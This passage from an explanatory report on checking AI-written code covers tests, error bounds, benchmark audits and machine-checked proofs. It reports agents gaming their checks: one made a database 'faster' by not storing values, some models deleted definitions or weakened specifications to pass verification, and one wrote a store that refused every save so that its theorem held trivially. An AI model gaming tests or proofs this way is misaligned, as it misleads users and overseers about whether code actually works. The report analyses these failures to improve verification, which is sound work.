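Constraints therefore help most when the rule accepts every valid program and the model often breaks it. They help small models and models writing in an unfamiliar language, like the one that kept trying to write Python in the equivalence tests. Qwen3-Coder-Next-80B made syntax errors in only 0.2 percent of its finished files, so the grammar had almost nothing to correct. The strongest models of late 2026 are far more capable than any in these experiments and probably gain little in average quality from grammar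 or type constraints, though someone who can't tolerate a single crash may still want the guarantee.

Several remedies can reduce the damage constraints do. Biagiola and colleagues trained two models to write programs that their checker accepts. This raised Qwen-2.5-32B's score under constraints from 72.3 to 77.6 percent, still below its score without constraints. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* proposes letting the model write a free draft first and applying the constraint only to the final version. *Metamodel-Guided LLM Decoding for Consistent DSL Generation* (2026) describes a system that rejects a partial text only if it has no valid completion, then returns to the last point that had one. If the system keeps failing, it enforces only the grammar, so the output is no longer guaranteed to satisfy the stronger rule.

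Checking less often also helps. Maghera and colleagues found that their solver performed worst in the middle of an expression, where a single letter could begin many names and formulas. By the end of the statement, usually only one possibility remained. *Verifiers in the Loop* (2026), which translates code between languages, runs compilers, type checkers and tests whenever the model completes a statement, a block or a function, and removes that piece if it fails. An ordinary compiler or verifier can check a finished function without having to account for what the model might write next.

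## What do passing tests and measured error rates establish?

The simplest way to check a function is to run it on some inputs and see whether the outputs are right. Most published figures for how well models write code come from such tests, which coding agents also use to decide when to stop revising.

A test consists of an input and some way to judge the output, usually an expected output that a person or a model wrote in advance. For the duplicates request, a test could give the program [2, 3, 1, 3] and expect [2, 3, 1]. If the program passes, it handles that list correctly, assuming the expected output is right. Passing is little evidence about other lists, because the program from the previous section that never looks at the last element also passes.

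A test can also be too strict. A program that returns the distinct values in sorted order fails the test above, although the postcondition allows any order. So a failed test proves that a program violates its specification only if the test accepts everything the specification allows.

### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet in use. If a tester draws n inputs at random from the same source, the probability that the program passes every test is

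(1 − p)ⁿ

After n passes and no failure, the tester wants to know how large p could still be. A common standard is to rule out any p that would make such a clean run less than 5 percent likely. The borderline value satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 passes with no failures, the failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. The 95 percent describes the method. If a program's failure rate is above 0.3 percent, fewer than 5 percent of testers who try 1,000 random inputs will see no failures.

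Random testing easily misses rare faults. If one input in a billion triggers a fault, the program passes a million random tests with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, or about 99.9 percent. A service that handles a billion inputs a day would still hit the fault about once a day. A tester would need three billion passing tests to lower the bound to one in a billion.

The rule of three holds only if the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in use. Suppose someone tests the duplicates program on lists of ten whole numbers, each drawn at random between 1 and a billion. Only about 45 in a billion of these lists contain a repeat, so a program that returns its input unchanged would have about a 96 percent chance of passing a million such tests. The rule would then put its failure rate below three in a million, even though it might fail on every real customer list.

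The rule also assumes that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. Suppose an agent writes 20 versions, each with an unrelated fault that affects 0.3 percent of inputs. Each version has about a 5 percent chance of passing 1,000 tests, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64 percent. If the agent submits a version that passes, its passing all the tests is no longer surprising. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) recommends running the final evaluation on inputs that played no part in development.

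### Fuzzing, properties and planted faults

Fuzzing supplies inputs that testers might not think of. A fuzzer starts from a few example inputs, changes them at random, runs the program on the results, and favors changes that reach new parts of the code. It reports crashes and similar misbehavior. In *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2026) call fuzzing the most successful automatic testing technique in practice. However, attempts to prove code correct have found faults that fuzzing missed.

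A fuzzer by itself does not check whether a program's answers are correct. A duplicates program whose whole body is `return a;` never crashes, so a fuzzer would report nothing. Fuzzers also favor inputs that reach new code over inputs that resemble ordinary use, so a million fuzzed inputs without a crash do not bound the crash rate in real use as a million random draws from that use would.

Property-based testing can check a program's output on any input without a list of expected outputs. The tester writes a condition that every output must meet, and a tool such as QuickCheck, first released for the language Haskell in 2000, generates random inputs and checks the condition on each output. For the duplicates program, the tester could use the two halves of the postcondition, which accept the sorted version along with the others. These conditions are a full or partial formal specification,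 but the tool checks them only on a sample of inputs, while a proof would cover every input.

Mutation testing measures how well tests detect faults. A tool plants a small fault in the code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the tests. If they all still pass, they may have a gap. For example, if the only test is [2, 3, 1, 3] → [2, 3, 1], it would miss a planted fault that makes the loop stop one element early. The tester could then add a list like [1, 2] to catch it. Some planted changes don't affect what the program does, so no test can detect them, and no general procedure can recognize all such changes. Mutation testing also seldom reveals a requirement that everyone forgot, because the planted faults are variations on existing code.

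### Patches that pass and are wrong

HumanEval and MBPP, the sets of short Python problems behind many of the older figures, average only 7.7 and 3 test inputs per problem, respectively. In 2023, EvalPlus used a model to propose more inputs and then varied them automatically, which produced about 80 times as many tests and lowered scores. Jeong and colleagues later saw a similar drop on APPS, a larger set of programming problems. GPT-4o solved 51.5 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 52.6 percent with the original tests, but 48.3 and 48.0 percent after the researchers added tests from a fuzzer, which reversed their order.

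Evaluators have since moved on to larger tasks. SWE-bench gives an agent a problem report from an open-source project and grades the agent's patch (its proposed code change) mostly with tests that the project's developers wrote for their own fix. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that people screened for clear descriptions and fair tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS* that the developers wrote these tests to check one patch, not to separate all correct patches from all incorrect ones.

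Researchers collected 11,041 patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, all written by the 30 top-ranked agents. A language model first wrote additional tests for the code affected by each fix. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches that the existing tests accepted, and further tests to reject those. The extended tests rejected 2,184 of the agents' patches, or 19.8 percent. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it from first place to fifth.

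In one task, the agents had to make Django, a framework for building websites in Python, supply a database password through an environment variable. Environment variables hold only text, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test tried only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed. Those patches fail if the password in the settings is a number. Whether they are wrong depends partly on the request, which, in Yu and colleagues' summary, does not mention numeric passwords.

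Earlier audits had found fewer wrong patches. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two of them. One examined 251 patches by a single agent and found that 12.75 percent were wrong even though they passed the tests. The other found an average of 7.8 percent across three systems on SWE-bench Verified. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an IBM agent that had to fix how a plotting library fits curves to data with missing values. Its patch was wrong but passed because the test did not check enough.

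Part of the increase probably comes from strengthening the tests for more tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, an earlier project, *UTBoost* (2025), had strengthened the tests for only 10 of the 500 tasks, which lowered the leading agent's score by one point. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks, which lowered it by 16.6 points. *UTBoost* also found that the software that reads the test results failed to recognize many of them, so the benchmark had counted 79 wrong patches as passed.

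But stronger tests can also be unfair, because they may demand something that the problem report does not. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for SWE-bench tasks with this flaw. It took patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, loosened the excessive requirement and graded them again. Depending on the procedure, 49 to 61 percent of 2,186 patches on the suspected tasks then passed, compared with at most 29 percent of 417 patches on other tasks. The patches may still contain other faults, but many had originally failed because of the test, not because they violated the request.

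Yu and colleagues tried to avoid this fault by having a model loosen tests that were tied to details of the developers' patch, and by having three models vote on whether alternative patches were equivalent to it. Some of the 2,184 rejections may still be mistaken, since models produced both the tests and the votes. *SWEPatchTest* (2026) proposes measuring test quality more directly by running the tests on a pool of correct patches and a pool of incorrect ones to see whether they distinguish the two.

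The agents in these audits are older than the best ones of late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. However, harder tasks do not necessarily have better tests. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for about as large a share of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro, where the best agent scored only 45.9 percent at the time.

### A database that stored nothing

Krentsel and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it did this by no longer storing the values. The benchmark generated its test values predictably from a starting number, the seed, so the new version kept only the seed and recomputed each value when needed.

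This was possible because the written requirements did not state that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, and because the test values were predictable, unlike real data. Krentsel and colleagues call the first problem a requirement gap, the difference between what people want and what they write down. They call the second a model gap, the difference between test conditions and real conditions (where "model" means a model of the environment). They admit that they had not thought to require a database to store data, and suspect that few people would.

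More tests of the same kind would not have helped. The program really did have a failure rate close to zero on predictable values, but it would have failed on almost anything a customer wanted to save. Unpredictable test values would have exposed the trick without supplying the missing requirement, so the next version might have kept the data only until the machine restarted.

People who write databases also work from incomplete requirements, but they know what a database is for and are unlikely to consider this shortcut. An agent can try far more versions than a person and keep whichever scores best. Krentsel and colleagues argue that every failed test and benchmark score gives it more information about what the evaluation rewards. A pass is therefore weaker evidence when the program was selected from many attempts because it passed.

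Benchmark results can also be misleading even when a program's answers are correct. *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a post on the Database Architects blog, examines GenDB-V, a database system that agents wrote and formally verified. Its creators report that it runs a standard set of queries 22 to 61 times as fast as two established systems. The post calculates that one of those systems needs about 540 milliseconds for the whole set, while reading the data from memory alone takes about 280, so ordinary query processing cannot be 22 times as fast. Most of the gain came from preparing data structures in advance for the benchmark's specific queries.

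GenDB-V also has a mode without these preparations, which is about three times as fast as competing systems. In this mode, the agents wrote code that relies on how the benchmark numbers its rows, for instance that customer k is always in row k − 1. The code checks that the data follow this pattern, so relying on it does not cause wrong answers, but users whose data lack such a pattern probably won't get the same speed.

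### When one model writes the code and the tests

Coding agents often write their own tests, which can catch slips such as a loop that stops too early. But if the model has misunderstood the request, the tests will probably contain the same misunderstanding. A model that reads "remove the duplicates" as "drop every value that occurs more than once" will write a program that returns [2, 1] for [2, 3, 1, 3] and a test that expects [2, 1], so the test will pass.

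Suppose a model misreads a certain kind of request in this way 10 percent of the time. If someone else writes the tests and independently makes the same mistake 10 percent of the time, the code and the tests will both contain the mistake in 1 percent of cases. If the code and the tests come from the same reading of the request, both will contain it in 10 percent of cases, and the tests will catch none of the misreadings.

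The choice of test inputs can have the same problem, since a model that forgets about empty lists when it writes a function may also forget to test them. Valentin and colleagues suspected that a model's code might look better on inputs proposed by the same model, so their experiments started from the inputs that came with the benchmarks. They did not measure how large the effect is.

A different model may catch some of these errors, since it will not make all the same mistakes. But Krentsel and colleagues point out that reviewers who see the same requirements, tests and background information all lack whatever these leave out. Similarly, Lorica (2026) says in *One question I'd ask every team building agents* that a second agent with the same incomplete requirements might also have missed that the database stored nothing. The missing information has to come from elsewhere, such as a user who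 writes down the result they want for [2, 3, 1, 3], or records of how the program behaves in real use.

### Limiting the share of wrong programs

Jeong and colleagues' selective generation method outputs "I don't know" when confidence is low, which limits the share of wrong programs among those it delivers. This rate differs from the one in the rule of three, which is how often a single program fails on different inputs.

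The method needs a confidence score for each program and a sample of programming problems with known solutions. The default score is the average log-probability the model assigned to the program's tokens. Jeong and colleagues ran a fuzzer on the known solutions to produce at least 600 pairs of inputs and correct outputs per problem, then tested the model's programs on these pairs.

The method then looks for the lowest confidence threshold that keeps errors within the limit. For each threshold it tries, it counts how many programs in the sample score above it and how many of those are wrong, then calculates how high the true error rate could plausibly be. If 300 programs score above the threshold and none is wrong, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 percent. If 15 of the 300 are wrong, an observed rate of 5 percent, the same reasoning gives an upper bound of about 8 percent. The actual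 calculation is slightly more cautious because it allows for trying several thresholds and for mistakes in the test-based labels.

In one experiment, Jeong and colleagues set a limit of 30 percent on the share of delivered programs that could be wrong, to be met with at least 90 percent probability. Without the method, 43 percent of GPT-4o's programs for the APPS problems were wrong. With it, 22 percent of the delivered programs were wrong, but the system answered only 34 percent of the problems. Out of 100 problems, the user would get about 26 right programs and 8 wrong ones, instead of 57 right and 43 wrong. The system withheld more than half of the correct programs because it could not distinguish them well enough from the incorrect ones.

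A better model loses less. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1:

| Limit on the share of wrong programs | Share actually wrong | Problems answered |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 23.4% | 100% |
| 30% | 23.3% | 99.5% |
| 25% | 18.3% | 77.8% |
| 20% | 13.2% | 51.5% |
| 15% | 4.3% | 7.6% |

The guarantee holds even if the confidence score is poor, but a poor score makes the guarantee less useful. Token probabilities are a poor guide to whether a program works, as the do-nothing `pass` example showed. With CodeLlama 13B, a small model, no threshold met the 30 percent limit, and the method could only report the lowest limit it could guarantee. The scores GPT-4o gave when asked to state its own confidence also failed to meet the chosen limit.

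These figures use a lenient standard, because by default a program counts as right if it would pass at least 65 percent of the generated tests. In a separate measurement, GPT-4o solved 48.3 percent of the APPS problems when a program had to pass every test and 57.7 percent when it could fail up to 30 percent of them, so many programs pass most of the tests but not all. Jeong and colleagues give an example of a faulty program that counts as correct under the 30 percent allowance. In the problem, people line up to play table tennis, the loser of each game goes to the back, and the program has to find the first player to win k games in a row. The program goes through the line only once and gets some cases wrong.

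The assumption that new requests resemble the sample can also fail over time. A company could build its sample from past requests for which it has trusted programs. If it then started a different kind of project, or its employees began to phrase requests differently, the limit might no longer hold.

### What disagreement reveals

Valentin and colleagues estimate errors without any known solution or expected output. They ask a model to write several programs for the same request, then run the programs on the same inputs. If two programs give different outputs for an input that has only one right output, at least one of them is wrong.

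This gives a lower bound on the error rate. Let π₁ and π₂ be two programs sampled independently from the model for the same request, X a random input, and f the function that gives the right output. The incoherence I is the probability that the two programs disagree, and the error E is the probability that a sampled program is wrong:

I = P(π₁(X) ≠ π₂(X)) and E = P(π₁(X) ≠ f(X))

If both programs were right about an input, they would agree on it. So whenever they disagree, π₁ is wrong or π₂ is wrong, and the probability of "one or the other" is at most the sum of the two probabilities. Each of these is E, because both programs come from the same distribution. Therefore

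I ≤ E + E, or E ≥ I / 2

If two sampled programs disagree on 20 percent of inputs, for example, their average error is at least 10 percent. This lower bound can be well below the true error. Suppose a model writes a correct program half the time and the same wrong program, which fails on every input, the other half. Two samples then disagree half the time, so the bound is 25 percent, while the true error is 50 percent.

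Valentin and colleagues tested 16 models from 2025 or earlier on HumanEval and on 426 problems from MBPP. For each problem, they sampled ten programs and ran them on 1,000 inputs made by a fuzzer. When at least some of the outputs were wrong, the programs disagreed with each other in 69 percent of cases on MBPP and 66 percent on HumanEval. Ranking the models by how often their programs disagreed gave nearly the same order as ranking them by correctness (rank correlations of 0.92 and 0.94).

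Sampling more programs reveals more errors, but with diminishing returns. For GPT-4o on MBPP, sampling two programs per problem detected 40 percent of the faulty cases, ten detected 72 percent, and fifty detected 81 percent. A higher temperature also helped, because it makes the samples more varied. Raising it from 0.2 to 1.0 increased detection on MBPP from 54 to 81 percent.

Valentin and colleagues say the method never raises a false alarm, but this follows from their assumption that every input has exactly one right output. The duplicates postcondition allows more than one. Given [2, 3, 1, 3], one program may return [2, 3, 1] and another [1, 2, 3], and both meet the specification. Programs can therefore also disagree because the specification leaves a choice open or because the request is ambiguous. In an experiment by Yang and colleagues, ambiguous wording made a model's programs differ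 more often. A user would want to know about an open choice or an ambiguous request, but neither proves that a program is wrong.

Agreement among sampled programs proves even less. When all the samples agreed on the test inputs, the average error was 19 percent on MBPP and 5 percent on HumanEval, compared with 30 and 11 percent over all problems. Agreement, like voting, can't reveal a mistake that all the samples share. At temperature zero, the model usually writes the same program every time, so agreement is almost automatic.

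More comparisons can't fix this, because the inequality only uses incoherence to give a minimum for the error. If a tester draws two new programs and a random input 3,000 times and never sees a disagreement, then by the rule of three the incoherence is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, but the error could still be anywhere from zero to 100 percent.

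## What does a machine-checked proof add, and how is one made?

Unlike tests, a proof can cover every possible list, because it deals with the program's loop one pass at a time, and every run of the loop is a series of such passes.

### A proof for the duplicates program

This program keeps the first copy of each value in a list a of length n:

```
r = []
i = 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] not in r:
        r.append(a[i])
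    i = i + 1
return r
```

The postcondition requires that r has no repeats and contains exactly the values in a. The loop may run any number of times, so nobody can write a separate argument for each case. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass. This one has three parts:

- 0 ≤ i ≤ n;
- r has no repeats;
- for every value x, x occurs in r if and only if x occurs among the first i values of a.

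For [2, 3, 1, 3], the variables change as follows:

| i | First i values of a | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [] | [] |
| 1 | [2] | [2] |
| 2 | [2, 3] | [2, 3] |
| 3 | [2, 3, 1] | [2, 3, 1] |
| 4 | [2, 3, 1, 3] | [2, 3, 1] |

The invariant is true at the start. The program has read nothing and r is empty, so r has no repeats and contains exactly the values read so far.

Now suppose the invariant is true and i < n, so the loop makes another pass. If a[i] is already in r, the program leaves r unchanged. If a[i] is not in r, the program appends it, and r still has no repeats because the new element differs from all the others. In both cases, r now contains exactly the values among the first i + 1 elements of a, without repeats. The program then adds 1 to i. The new i is at most n because the old one was less than n, so the invariant is true again.

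The loop stops only when i < n is false. Since i is never more than n, i must then equal n. The first i values are now the whole list, so the invariant implies the postcondition.

This establishes partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the loop to end. The number n − i is never negative and falls by 1 on every pass, so the loop ends after n passes. The proof needs this step because a loop with an empty body would preserve its invariants and run forever, as Dafny's beginners' guide points out.

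The same reasoning exposes the bug in the program from earlier sections that skips the last element. Its loop condition is `i < n - 1`, so on a nonempty list it stops with i = n − 1. The invariant still holds before the loop and after every pass, but at the end it covers only the first n − 1 values, so the postcondition doesn't follow. With `i <= n`, the proof would fail at a different step, because the last pass would read a[n], which does not exist.

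Finding the invariant is often the hardest part. A useful invariant has to be true at the start, stay true after each pass and be strong enough to imply the postcondition when the loop ends. "r has no repeats" is true throughout but too weak, since a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it too. "r contains exactly the values in a" is what we want at the end, but it is usually false at the start.

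More efficient code needs more invariants. The verified Toccata program from the first section, Filliâtre's *Removing duplicate elements in an array, using a mutable set*, keeps a set of the values it has seen so that it doesn't have to search the output each time. It counts the distinct values in one loop, creates an array of that size, and fills the array in a second loop. The second loop has five invariants. One is that the set contains only values the first loop found, which helps show that the array has enough room. Why3, the verification tool, splits the proof into more than two dozen small statements, and automatic solvers took less than half a second to prove each one listed.

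### From code to formulas

Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for the language Rust, generate such statements automatically. Gladshtein and Leino (2026) describe the usual process in *Formalization of a Realistic Verification-Condition Generator for an Intermediate Verification Language*. The tool translates the program into a simpler language designed for verification, and then into logical formulas called verification conditions. If all of these conditions are true, the program meets its specification.

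The tool can produce the formulas by working backward from what must be true after a statement runs. If i ≤ n must hold after `i = i + 1`, then i + 1 ≤ n must hold before it. This is the statement's weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the desired result. The loop runs only if i < n, so the tool has to show that i < n implies i + 1 ≤ n, which is true for whole numbers.

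Working backward through an unknown number of passes would never end, so the tool cuts the loop at its invariant. It considers one pass from arbitrary values of i and r, about which it assumes only the invariant and the loop condition. For a pass that reads a new value, one of the resulting formulas is

i < n ∧ a[i] ∉ r ∧ (∀x, x ∈ r ⟺ x ∈ a[0..i]) ⟹ (∀x, x ∈ r + [a[i]] ⟺ x ∈ a[0..i+1])

where a[0..i] means the first i values of a, and r + [a[i]] is r with a[i] appended. The tool passes the formula to an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories") such as Z3, which looks for values that make it false. If the solver proves that there are none, the formula holds for lists of every length. For the faulty program, a solver could find a = [1, 2], r = [1] and i = 1, where the loop has stopped and the postcondition is false.

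The solver may also fail to find a proof that exists. *Towards AI-Assisted Synthesis of Verified Dafny Methods* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2024) notes that this sometimes happens with Z3, and that programmers then have to add intermediate claims. Verus's guide gives proofs by induction as an example of what solvers usually can't do alone. In an example by Misu and colleagues, a method that finds the smallest number in an array needs six lines of specifications and invariants for a five-line body.

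Dafny and Verus check each function separately. When one function calls another, the verifier uses only the called function's specification, not its code, so large programs can be verified in pieces. A program that calls the duplicates function can rely on the result having no repeats, but not on the order of the values, even though the code keeps the first copy of each value. A model can later replace the function with one that sorts its output, and the proofs about the rest of the program will still hold.

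### Proofs that a kernel checks

Dafny gives the user a verdict from its solver, while Lean and Rocq produce an explicit proof that their kernel checks step by step. Lean and Rocq treat a proof as a kind of program. For example, a proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B, and the kernel checks that the function has this type.

Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues (2026), in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis*, give a small example in Rocq. The specification of a counter says that a new counter reads 0, and that adding one to it raises the reading by one:

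read(inc(s)) = 1 + read(s)

One implementation stores the count as the length of a list, so `inc` adds an item to the front and `read` returns the length. To check the equation, Rocq replaces `inc` and `read` with their definitions. By definition, the length of a list with an item added to the front is 1 plus the length of the original list, so both sides are the same and the proof is finished.

People rarely write every step of a longer proof themselves. They use tactics, which are programs that search for the steps. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to Lean's proof checking, explains that users don't have to trust tactics, however complicated, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. The same applies to a language model that writes proofs. Lean's developers keep the kernel small so that people have less code to trust, as the guide's chapter *What is the kernel?* explains.

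Lean can also divide a program into verification conditions, as Dafny does. Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* applies this to a function that reports whether a list contains duplicates. The function stores the values it has read and stops when one repeats. The programmer has to supply the invariant that the stored values are exactly those read so far and that none has repeated. Lean then proves the rest automatically. Lean can also suggest an invariant, but its suggestion here covers only the start and end of the loop and is too weak for the proof.

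### Joining a model to a verifier

A language model can suggest the invariants and intermediate claims that automatic tools can't find, and a wrong suggestion does little harm because the verifier will reject it. Shefer, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Enable Verification in Mainstream Programming?*, describe a procedure that many later systems share:

1. The model receives a formal specification and writes a program with invariants and other hints for the proof.
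2. The verifier checks it.
3. If the check fails, the software sends the error messages back to the model, which revises its answer. Shefer and colleagues allowed five rounds of this.
4. If the check succeeds, the software makes sure that the model has not altered the specification, and then returns the program.

Suppose the model writes a program that appends every value to r without checking for duplicates. It will get an error message that the loop might not preserve "r has no repeats", which shows where to look. When Shefer and colleagues had a model complete proofs in Dafny, this kind of error was the most common. It occurred 175 times, compared with 17 times for an invariant that was false at the start.

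The last step of the procedure matters because a model can make verification succeed without solving the task. Shefer and colleagues saw models delete definitions and simplify preconditions and postconditions. Programmers in verification languages can also use placeholder commands that make the verifier accept a claim without proof. Verus's guide shows that after `assume(false)`, the verifier accepts that 2 + 2 = 5. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The editor can show a theorem as proved even if it depends on another theorem that contains `sorry`, although a separate command lists every such assumption.

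Lean's reference manual recommends treating unreviewed proofs from AI systems as possibly malicious, and describes a tool called `comparator` for checking them. Someone trustworthy first writes a file that states the theorem without a proof. The tool then checks that the submitted theorem and all the definitions it uses match this file exactly, that the proof uses only permitted assumptions, and that every chosen kernel accepts it.

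### What the procedure guarantees

The argument for a guarantee needs these premises:

- The verifier is sound.
- The specification it checks is the agreed one, and the proof contains no unproved assumptions beyond those the user has permitted.
- The system returns a program only if the verifier has accepted it, and nobody changes the program afterward.

Every returned program therefore meets the specification. The model's error rate doesn't affect this conclusion, because none of the premises are about the model. If someone changes `<` to `<=` after the check, however, the guarantee no longer applies.

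The more versions of a program an agent tries, the more likely it is that a faulty one passes the tests by luck. A sound verifier rejects every faulty version, however many the agent tries. The agent can make as many attempts as its budget allows without weakening the guarantee, unless one of them exploits a fault in the verifier.

But the system may return nothing. If each attempt independently has a probability q of success, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

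1 − (1 − q)^k

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q = 0.2, the chance of at least one success in k = 20 attempts is 98.8 percent. With 50 attempts it is about 99.999 percent, but it never reaches 100. The first success takes five attempts on average.

Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. In *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues gave models 57 small specifications and ran each model ten times on each. The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced verified code in 79 percent of runs. If every run had an independent 79 percent chance of success, all ten would fail on only about one task in six million. Instead, all ten failed on 8 of the 57 tasks and all ten succeeded on 37, so asking again would have helped with at most the other 12. Each run started without the error messages from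 earlier attempts, and a system that uses those messages could do better.

### Proving the code after writing it

The simplest design is to write the program first and prove it correct afterward. This is the natural choice for existing code, and it works well when functions are small. But one correct program can be much harder to prove correct than another, and a model may be unable to predict how hard the proof will be for the code it has written.

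Agarwal and colleagues test this with their system, IDS, on distributed key-value stores, which keep copies of their data on several computers and have to behave properly in whatever order messages arrive. One specification, read-your-writes, requires that a client who saves a value never gets an older one back. Causal consistency, which is much harder, requires that anyone who sees an update can also see every earlier update it depended on.

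The researchers gave seven specifications of this kind to IDS and to two ordinary coding agents, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Each had to write a store and prove it correct in Rocq. They made three attempts per specification:

| Specification | Codex | Claude Code | IDS | Typical time and cost for IDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-your-writes | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 2 hours, $52 |
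| Monotonic writes | 2/3 | 3/3 | 3/3 | 3 hours, $58 |
| Both of the above | 0/3 | 1/3 | 3/3 | 5 hours, $93 |
| Monotonic reads | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 7 hours, $102 |
| Causal consistency (earlier, published version) | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 hours, $148 |
| Causal consistency (new version) | 0/3 | 0/3 | 2/3 | 11 hours, $155 |
| Causal consistency with labels | 0/3 | 0/3 | 3/3 | 10 hours, $136 |

The ordinary agents wrote the code first and treated the proof as a final check. They organized the data the way the specification suggested, kept that arrangement when the proof became difficult, and ran out of time or money. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap may now be smaller.

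In another experiment, Codex wrote 100 candidate programs for each of four specifications, without proofs, and chose the best. The researchers tested the chosen programs in a deliberately difficult scenario and then had IDS try to prove them correct. One of the four passed both checks when Codex had the formal specification, and none did when it had only a paragraph of English. Two of the four programs in each group failed the test, which shows that they violate the specification. The other three passed the test, but IDS didn't prove them correct before the budget ran out, so they may be correct.

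### Developing code and proof together

IDS builds the program and the proof in small steps. Rocq has a placeholder, `Admitted`, for unfinished parts. In the counter example, the model could store the count as a list and write `read`, leaving `inc` and its proof for later. Rocq would check that the finished parts are valid and fit together. This approval is provisional, because a claim behind a placeholder may turn out to be false or impossible to prove. But the check catches many mistakes before the model builds more code on them.

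If the number of placeholders stops falling, another agent intervenes. It may suggest an intermediate theorem or start again with a new design. IDS solved the published version of causal consistency by changing the design. Its first design stored all the data on each computer as one large object, so the proof had to deal with every key and every message at once and got stuck. IDS then gave each key its own small table, which split the proof into manageable cases. The result was 3,037 lines long and included 79 proved lemmas.

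Human experts needed 9 to 12 months for the original proof. It has been public since 2016, so the model may have seen it during training. That alone can't explain IDS's success, because Codex, its main model, never finished the task without the rest of the system.

Agarwal and colleagues also switched off parts of IDS to see which mattered. When IDS had to complete the code before starting the proof, it solved 160 of the 189 small Lean tasks in a benchmark called VERINA, compared with 176 normally. The drop was much larger on the key-value stores, where only read-your-writes still succeeded in most attempts. Writing the code first therefore makes little difference for short functions but a large one for systems whose proofs depend on how they organize data. Replacing Rocq's detailed error messages with a bare "accepted" or "rejected" had an even larger effect. IDS then solved only 110 of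 the VERINA tasks and no specification more than once in three attempts.

Someone still has to write the formal specification. An expert helped write the six new specifications, which total 1,018 lines. They leave out much of what a commercial store needs, such as recovering from faults or adding computers while it runs. A useless program can also have a valid proof. In one run without the usual final audit, the agent wrote a store that refused every request to save data, which made the theorem trivially true.

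### Building the program from its specification

Correctness by construction starts with the specification and divides it into smaller ones until a line or two of code can satisfy each. Each division follows a rule, and a verifier immediately checks that the rule's conditions are met.

For the duplicates program, the developer starts with {true} S {postcondition}, where S is a program not yet written. One rule splits S into a part that must make the invariant true and a part that must get from the invariant to the postcondition. The first part only needs to set r to an empty list and i to 0. Another rule turns the second part into a loop, provided that the invariant and i ≥ n together imply the postcondition. If the developer has left "r has no repeats" out of the invariant, this check fails before the developer writes the loop body. A further rule divides the body into a case where a[i]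 is already in r and a case where it is new. The code for the new case has its own precondition and postcondition, which `r.append(a[i])` satisfies.

Kodetzki and colleagues had models fill such gaps in Java programs. Their 57 specifications came from 15 methods, including simple algorithms, a list and a bank account, and the verifier KeY checked each answer. Claude Opus 4.7 produced verified code in 78.95 percent of runs. Including ten runs in which the code was correct but KeY could not prove it raises the figure to 80.70 percent, though those runs come without a guarantee. The other models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5, produced verified code in 67 to 72 percent. An older synthesis method without a language model solved only 6 of the 57 tasks, because it supports only basic assignments and can't modify arrays or call methods.

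Across the four models, 41 percent of the failures were empty answers. Another 25 percent were wrong code with no common pattern, and 21 percent were code that referred to objects incorrectly. In the remaining 14 percent, the code was correct but KeY could not handle its recursive call. The system would reject all of these answers, so none of the wrong code would be used.

The models only had to supply short pieces of code. People had already done most of the difficult work by providing the specifications, the loops and their invariants, so these rates don't mean that the models could write four-fifths of all programs this way. A method is also finished only when every gap in it has a verified answer, and some methods had seven gaps. Kodetzki and colleagues suggest better prompts, simpler specifications or stronger reasoning for the gaps that models never filled. Their models could not rearrange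 the program around a gap, as IDS did when it gave each key its own table.

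## How well do models now write code with proofs?

Before language models, a machine-checked proof of a useful program took specialists years. The usual comparison is seL4, a microkernel (the innermost part of an operating system). *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and that its 200,000 lines of proof took 20 person-years. That is 23 lines of proof per line of C, and about two verified lines of C per person per working day.

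In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to change the economics of proving code correct, and would prefer AI-generated code with a proof to handwritten code without one. Models have since become much better at writing proofs, but their success rates depend heavily on what they are given at the start and on how much of the program's behavior the theorem covers.

### Short functions

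*VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 189 Lean tasks on which Agarwal and colleagues later tested IDS. Each task has an English description, a reference program, a formal specification and a set of tests. Half of the reference programs have nine lines or fewer, and the longest has 38.

One task is to remove the element at position k from an array s. The precondition is that k is smaller than the length of s. The postcondition has three parts:

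- the result is one element shorter than s;
- the elements before position k are unchanged;
- the elements after position k have each moved one place to the left.

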